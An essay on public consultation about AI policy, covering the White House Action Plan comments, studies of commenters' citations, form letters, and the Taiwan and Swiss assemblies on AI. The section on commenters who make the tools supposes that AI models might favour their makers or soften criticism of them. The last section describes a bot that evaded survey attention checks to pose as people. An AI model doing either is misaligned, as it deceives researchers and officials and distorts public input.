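The "civil society" group is very broad, including individuals, universities, trade associations and even companies such as PepsiCo. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 organisations, which leaves about 9,300 individuals, or 92 percent of the total.

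Nearly all those individuals were worried about AI developers infringing copyright, according to the IAPP. The plan, published on 23 July 2025, did not mention copyright. It also left out federal privacy legislation and limits on high-risk uses of AI, which many organisations had requested. It did take up common requests for AI education and investment in the electricity grid. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns and gave less space to those of individuals.

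This overlap does not show that companies' comments shaped the plan. Trump's order had already set the goal of removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and many companies wanted the same thing. Many creative workers made clear in their comments that they felt wronged, but the office had no legal duty to answer significant comments because it had asked for information and not proposed a rule.

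Carvão and colleagues call the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, which is too strong a claim because the respondents chose to write in.

### Smaller consultations

Most consultations on AI receive far fewer responses. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three. An Australian discussion paper on responsible AI drew 510 submissions, a US request for comment on AI models that anyone can download drew 326, and a Colombian plan for ethical AI drew 73. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments and 36 percent of the published Australian ones, while academics supplied 58 percent of the Colombian responses.

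Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments because less than 1 percent of the population took part. That standard is unrealistic, since 1 percent of the US population would be more than three million people. A small consultation can still be useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received just over 60 responses to its draft, summarised them and explained how the final version had changed. Aaronson and Moreno's more serious finding is that officials in the three countries showed little sign of responding to what people had told them.

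### The evidence that commenters supply

Four University of Washington researchers examined what commenters contribute in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They searched the *Federal Register* for eight AI terms and got 208 results. From these they kept 40 dockets at ten agencies that were mainly about AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They then worked as follows:

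1. They collected 13,698 comments, using records requests for 146 that were not public.
2. They removed 10,452 comments that were shorter than two pages.
3. They removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-identical letters, which left 2,664 comments.
4. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited.
5. They sorted the sources by type and compared groups of commenters, allowing for the length of each comment.

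The table shows how often each group cited sources compared with businesses, whose rate is set at 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Open comment therefore still gives regulators a good deal of documented evidence, much of it from outside the companies they might regulate. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but they found no reliable difference between groups. Instead, 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

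A citation count does not show whether a source is sound or supports the claim. A company's unpublished test results might contain no citations and still be the most useful evidence in a docket. The researchers also could not measure whether the evidence affected any decision.

The two-page minimum affected individuals most, who wrote at least 8,327 of the comments it removed. It would have excluded a nurse's one-paragraph account of how a diagnostic tool failed. Because the study covers only the longer comments, it cannot show whether the short ones were worth reading.

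### Copyright and "accuracy"

The US Copyright Office ran a consultation about as large as the White House's. In August 2023 it asked for comments on AI and copyright, including whether developers need permission to train models on protected works, and it received more than 10,000. It then published a report in three parts. The part on training, released as a pre-publication version in May 2025, cites individual comments throughout, so readers can check which arguments the office considered and how it assessed them. Readers of the Action Plan cannot do this.

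In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. General statements of policy are exempt from notice-and-comment requirements, so the FTC did not have to seek comments.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint comment against the proposal. As they describe it, a developer that put an undisclosed ideological aim ahead of accuracy would have to change its system or attach a prominent disclaimer. They argue that this assumes a model has a neutral version to return to. After its initial training, they say, a model is of little practical use until developers choose how it should behave. They add that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that classifies medical scans, but not for everything a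 chatbot might write.

They also argue that the statement would violate the First Amendment, exceed the FTC's authority and be vague enough to let officials put informal pressure on developers. The FTC may have answers to these arguments, but it can learn from the comment which ones it is likely to face in court. The comment would be just as useful for this if no one else had signed it.

### Templates and machine-written comments

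*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found templated letters. Software flagged any two comments in the same docket that were more than 90 percent alike, and a manual check confirmed 47 near-duplicate pairs. In the pair the paper publishes, both writers call themselves "an everyday American". One is an artist in the animation industry, and the other owns a small business with clients in entertainment. Both complain in almost the same words that OpenAI and Google are seeking exceptions to copyright law.

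The letters probably come from the Action Plan docket, since both companies had raised copyright in their responses to that request. Nothing suggests the letters are false, since two people may each have adapted the same form letter to their own work.

The 47 pairs are a minimum, because the researchers removed short comments before looking for duplicates, and form letters are often short. Their method would also miss copies that had been fully reworded.

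None of these studies included a test of whether a machine had written the comments, or a survey of the people named to confirm that they had sent them. No such check of the Copyright Office or FTC dockets appears to have been published either. Results from dockets on other subjects vary too widely to be a guide. The Action Plan responses are public, so researchers could run a detector on them.

### When the commenter makes the tools

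Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all responded to the White House's request. People can use these companies' models to write comments, and researchers and officials can use them to sort and summarise the comments. The companies have a stake in AI proposals that they don't obviously have in one about, say, fishing quotas, and their models may be sorting their own comments along with those of their critics.

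Carvão and colleagues tried models from OpenAI and Google on the Action Plan responses and chose Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash because it cost much less. The two models agreed on the type of commenter about 99 percent of the time, but on the commenter's general view of AI only about 85 percent of the time. Both companies had filed responses themselves, so agreement between their models would not rule out a shared bias.

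Gemini also filtered out responses under the researchers' rule about vague or unserious comments, including one stating that "AI has no place in the future of America". A person applying the rule might have discarded that comment too. Still, opposing all use of AI is a policy position, and AI companies benefit if software discards comments that express it.

None of these studies tested whether a model favours its maker. The people who write the prompts can also introduce a slant. In the benchmark by Spangher and colleagues, models agreed least with labour unions. One of the prompts told them to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts but did not mention unions, which may explain part of the gap.

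The problem would become more serious if agencies relied on models to weigh comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by issue and weight them by type, and that they publish the weights. Form letters, for example, would count as a sign of public interest but not as independent technical evidence. Outsiders could then object to the weights, but they would also need to check how the model had applied them.

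An agency can test a model for favouritism by swapping the names of companies and critics, much as Kim and colleagues tested for bias. It should also check a sample of the model's answers by hand. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, an Anthropic model classified 1,355 citations, and the researchers found that 620 of the 623 they checked by hand were correct. That is reassuring for a simple task, but judging whether a critic's argument is substantive is harder.

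Officials have less control over drafting, since they cannot see whether a chatbot weakened someone's criticism of the company that made it. Only the commenter can catch that, by reading the letter before sending it.

### Choosing people at random

Officials can avoid much of the distortion that campaigns cause by choosing people at random and asking them to take part. There are three main ways to do this:

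- A **survey** asks everyone in the sample the same questions, usually without giving them much information first.
- A **deliberative poll** gives the sample briefing material and time to talk in small groups and question experts. Organisers usually survey participants before and after, to see what they think once they know more.
- A **citizens' assembly** brings together a smaller group for several days to write recommendations.

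Taiwan and French-speaking Switzerland have both used random invitations to consult people about AI:

| | Taiwan, March 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitations | 200,000 text messages | 7,000 letters |
| Valid replies | 1,760 (0.9%) | 734 (10.5%) |
| Participants | 447 | 40 |
| Length | One afternoon, online | Four days, in person |

### Taiwan's deliberative poll

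Taiwan's government wanted the public's views on how large platforms should use AI against false information, at a time when fraudsters were using celebrity deepfakes in advertisements. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, the organisers sent text messages to randomly generated mobile numbers through the government's 111 service. They chose participants to match the population by sex, age and region.

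Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes an assembly whose participants met in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who work with digital technology. Participants disagreed about whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. Many wanted public evaluation of AI systems and heavy fines for abuse. They also leaned towards giving each user a unique anonymous digital ID, much like a personhood credential.

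Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it. According to Tang, legislators passed a digital signature law in May and an anti-fraud law in July. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* reports that the anti-fraud law heavily fines platforms that fail to remove verifiably fake and misleading content, such as fabricated celebrity endorsements. Tang also cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025.

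Tang has an obvious interest in the project's success, and the evidence for its influence is incomplete. When the ministry wrote up the results after mid-April, the cabinet had recently proposed a draft of the anti-fraud law, and the ministry said only that participants' opinions corresponded to that draft. The assembly may have shaped the law or given public backing to one that officials already wanted. The fall in scams, if the figures are right, is evidence that the law worked, but it is weak evidence of the assembly's contribution to the law.

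### Switzerland's citizens' assembly

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually full account of who dropped out at each stage. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, asking people to complete an online survey and say whether they would attend for four days. Of the 734 who replied, 177 volunteered. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population.

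| Share of each group | Answered the survey (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the right politically (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were better educated, less right-wing and more likely to live near the university than the survey respondents. The draw corrected some of this imbalance but could not correct for the 90 percent of people who never replied. The organisers suspect that the subject put off people unfamiliar with AI. If so, the survey's estimate that 87 percent of people use AI is probably too high. Auerbach found the same kind of problem in the survey of federal employees.

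In the survey, 70 percent wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, and 90 percent wanted AI systems to tell users they were talking to a machine. The assembly's 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright protection and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. No public body had promised to act on them, and the organisers describe them as material for future debate.

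The organisers also had an interest in the outcome. Participants recommended long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient, after the centre's professor had given the main introduction to the subject. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel pushed. But a sponsor that wants to avoid doubts about its influence should let someone else choose the speakers.

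### What a random sample cannot replace

A small random sample gives only a rough estimate of what a population thinks. Even if everyone invited had replied, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for Taiwan's 447 participants and about 15 for Switzerland's 40. An assembly of 40 is therefore better for producing reasons and proposals than for measuring opinion. Surveys also measure opinion only on the questions they include. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals for regulating AI.

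The Swiss project shows how discussion can add to a survey. The survey asked people to pick their priorities for AI policy from six options that did not include copyright, but the assembly raised it. Americans had already raised copyright in thousands of responses to the White House, without being given it as an option.

Open comment is also much better than random sampling at finding rare knowledge. If 200 people in the United States know that a hiring program rejects applicants who use screen readers, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of including any of them. A public notice invites all 200 to comment, though some will never see it.

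Assemblies are also poorly suited to specialist questions. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that they can set norms about safety and responsibility but should not diagnose a technical failure, because members rarely have the expertise and sharing the details with them could create risks.

Consulting a sample of the public also cannot meet a US agency's legal duties in rulemaking. An agency could commission a survey or a citizens' assembly and add the results to the docket, but it would still have to take comments from everyone else and answer the significant ones.

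Interest in assemblies on AI is growing. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, Landemore proposed a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). Ireland's earlier assemblies had influence partly because the government and parliament took up their recommendations. One assembly led to the 2018 referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

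### AI that answers surveys

Language models can also fill in online surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the standard questions researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. It could answer consistently as an invented person.

A modest number of such replies can change a survey's result. If a share *c* of respondents are fake and all support a proposal, and a share *p* of real respondents support it, measured support will be (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*. With 45 percent support among real respondents and 10 percent of all respondents fake, measured support is 50.5 percent, a false majority.

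The risk is greatest in surveys that anyone can join through a link or a paid panel. If organisers choose the addresses and post a single-use code to each, an outsider cannot add invented people. But a recipient can still have a chatbot answer, and researchers would then be recording the chatbot's output instead of that person's opinions. Telephone interviews make this harder for now, though synthetic voices are improving. Meeting in person is the safest option and the most expensive. The 40 people in Switzerland deliberated without using AI.
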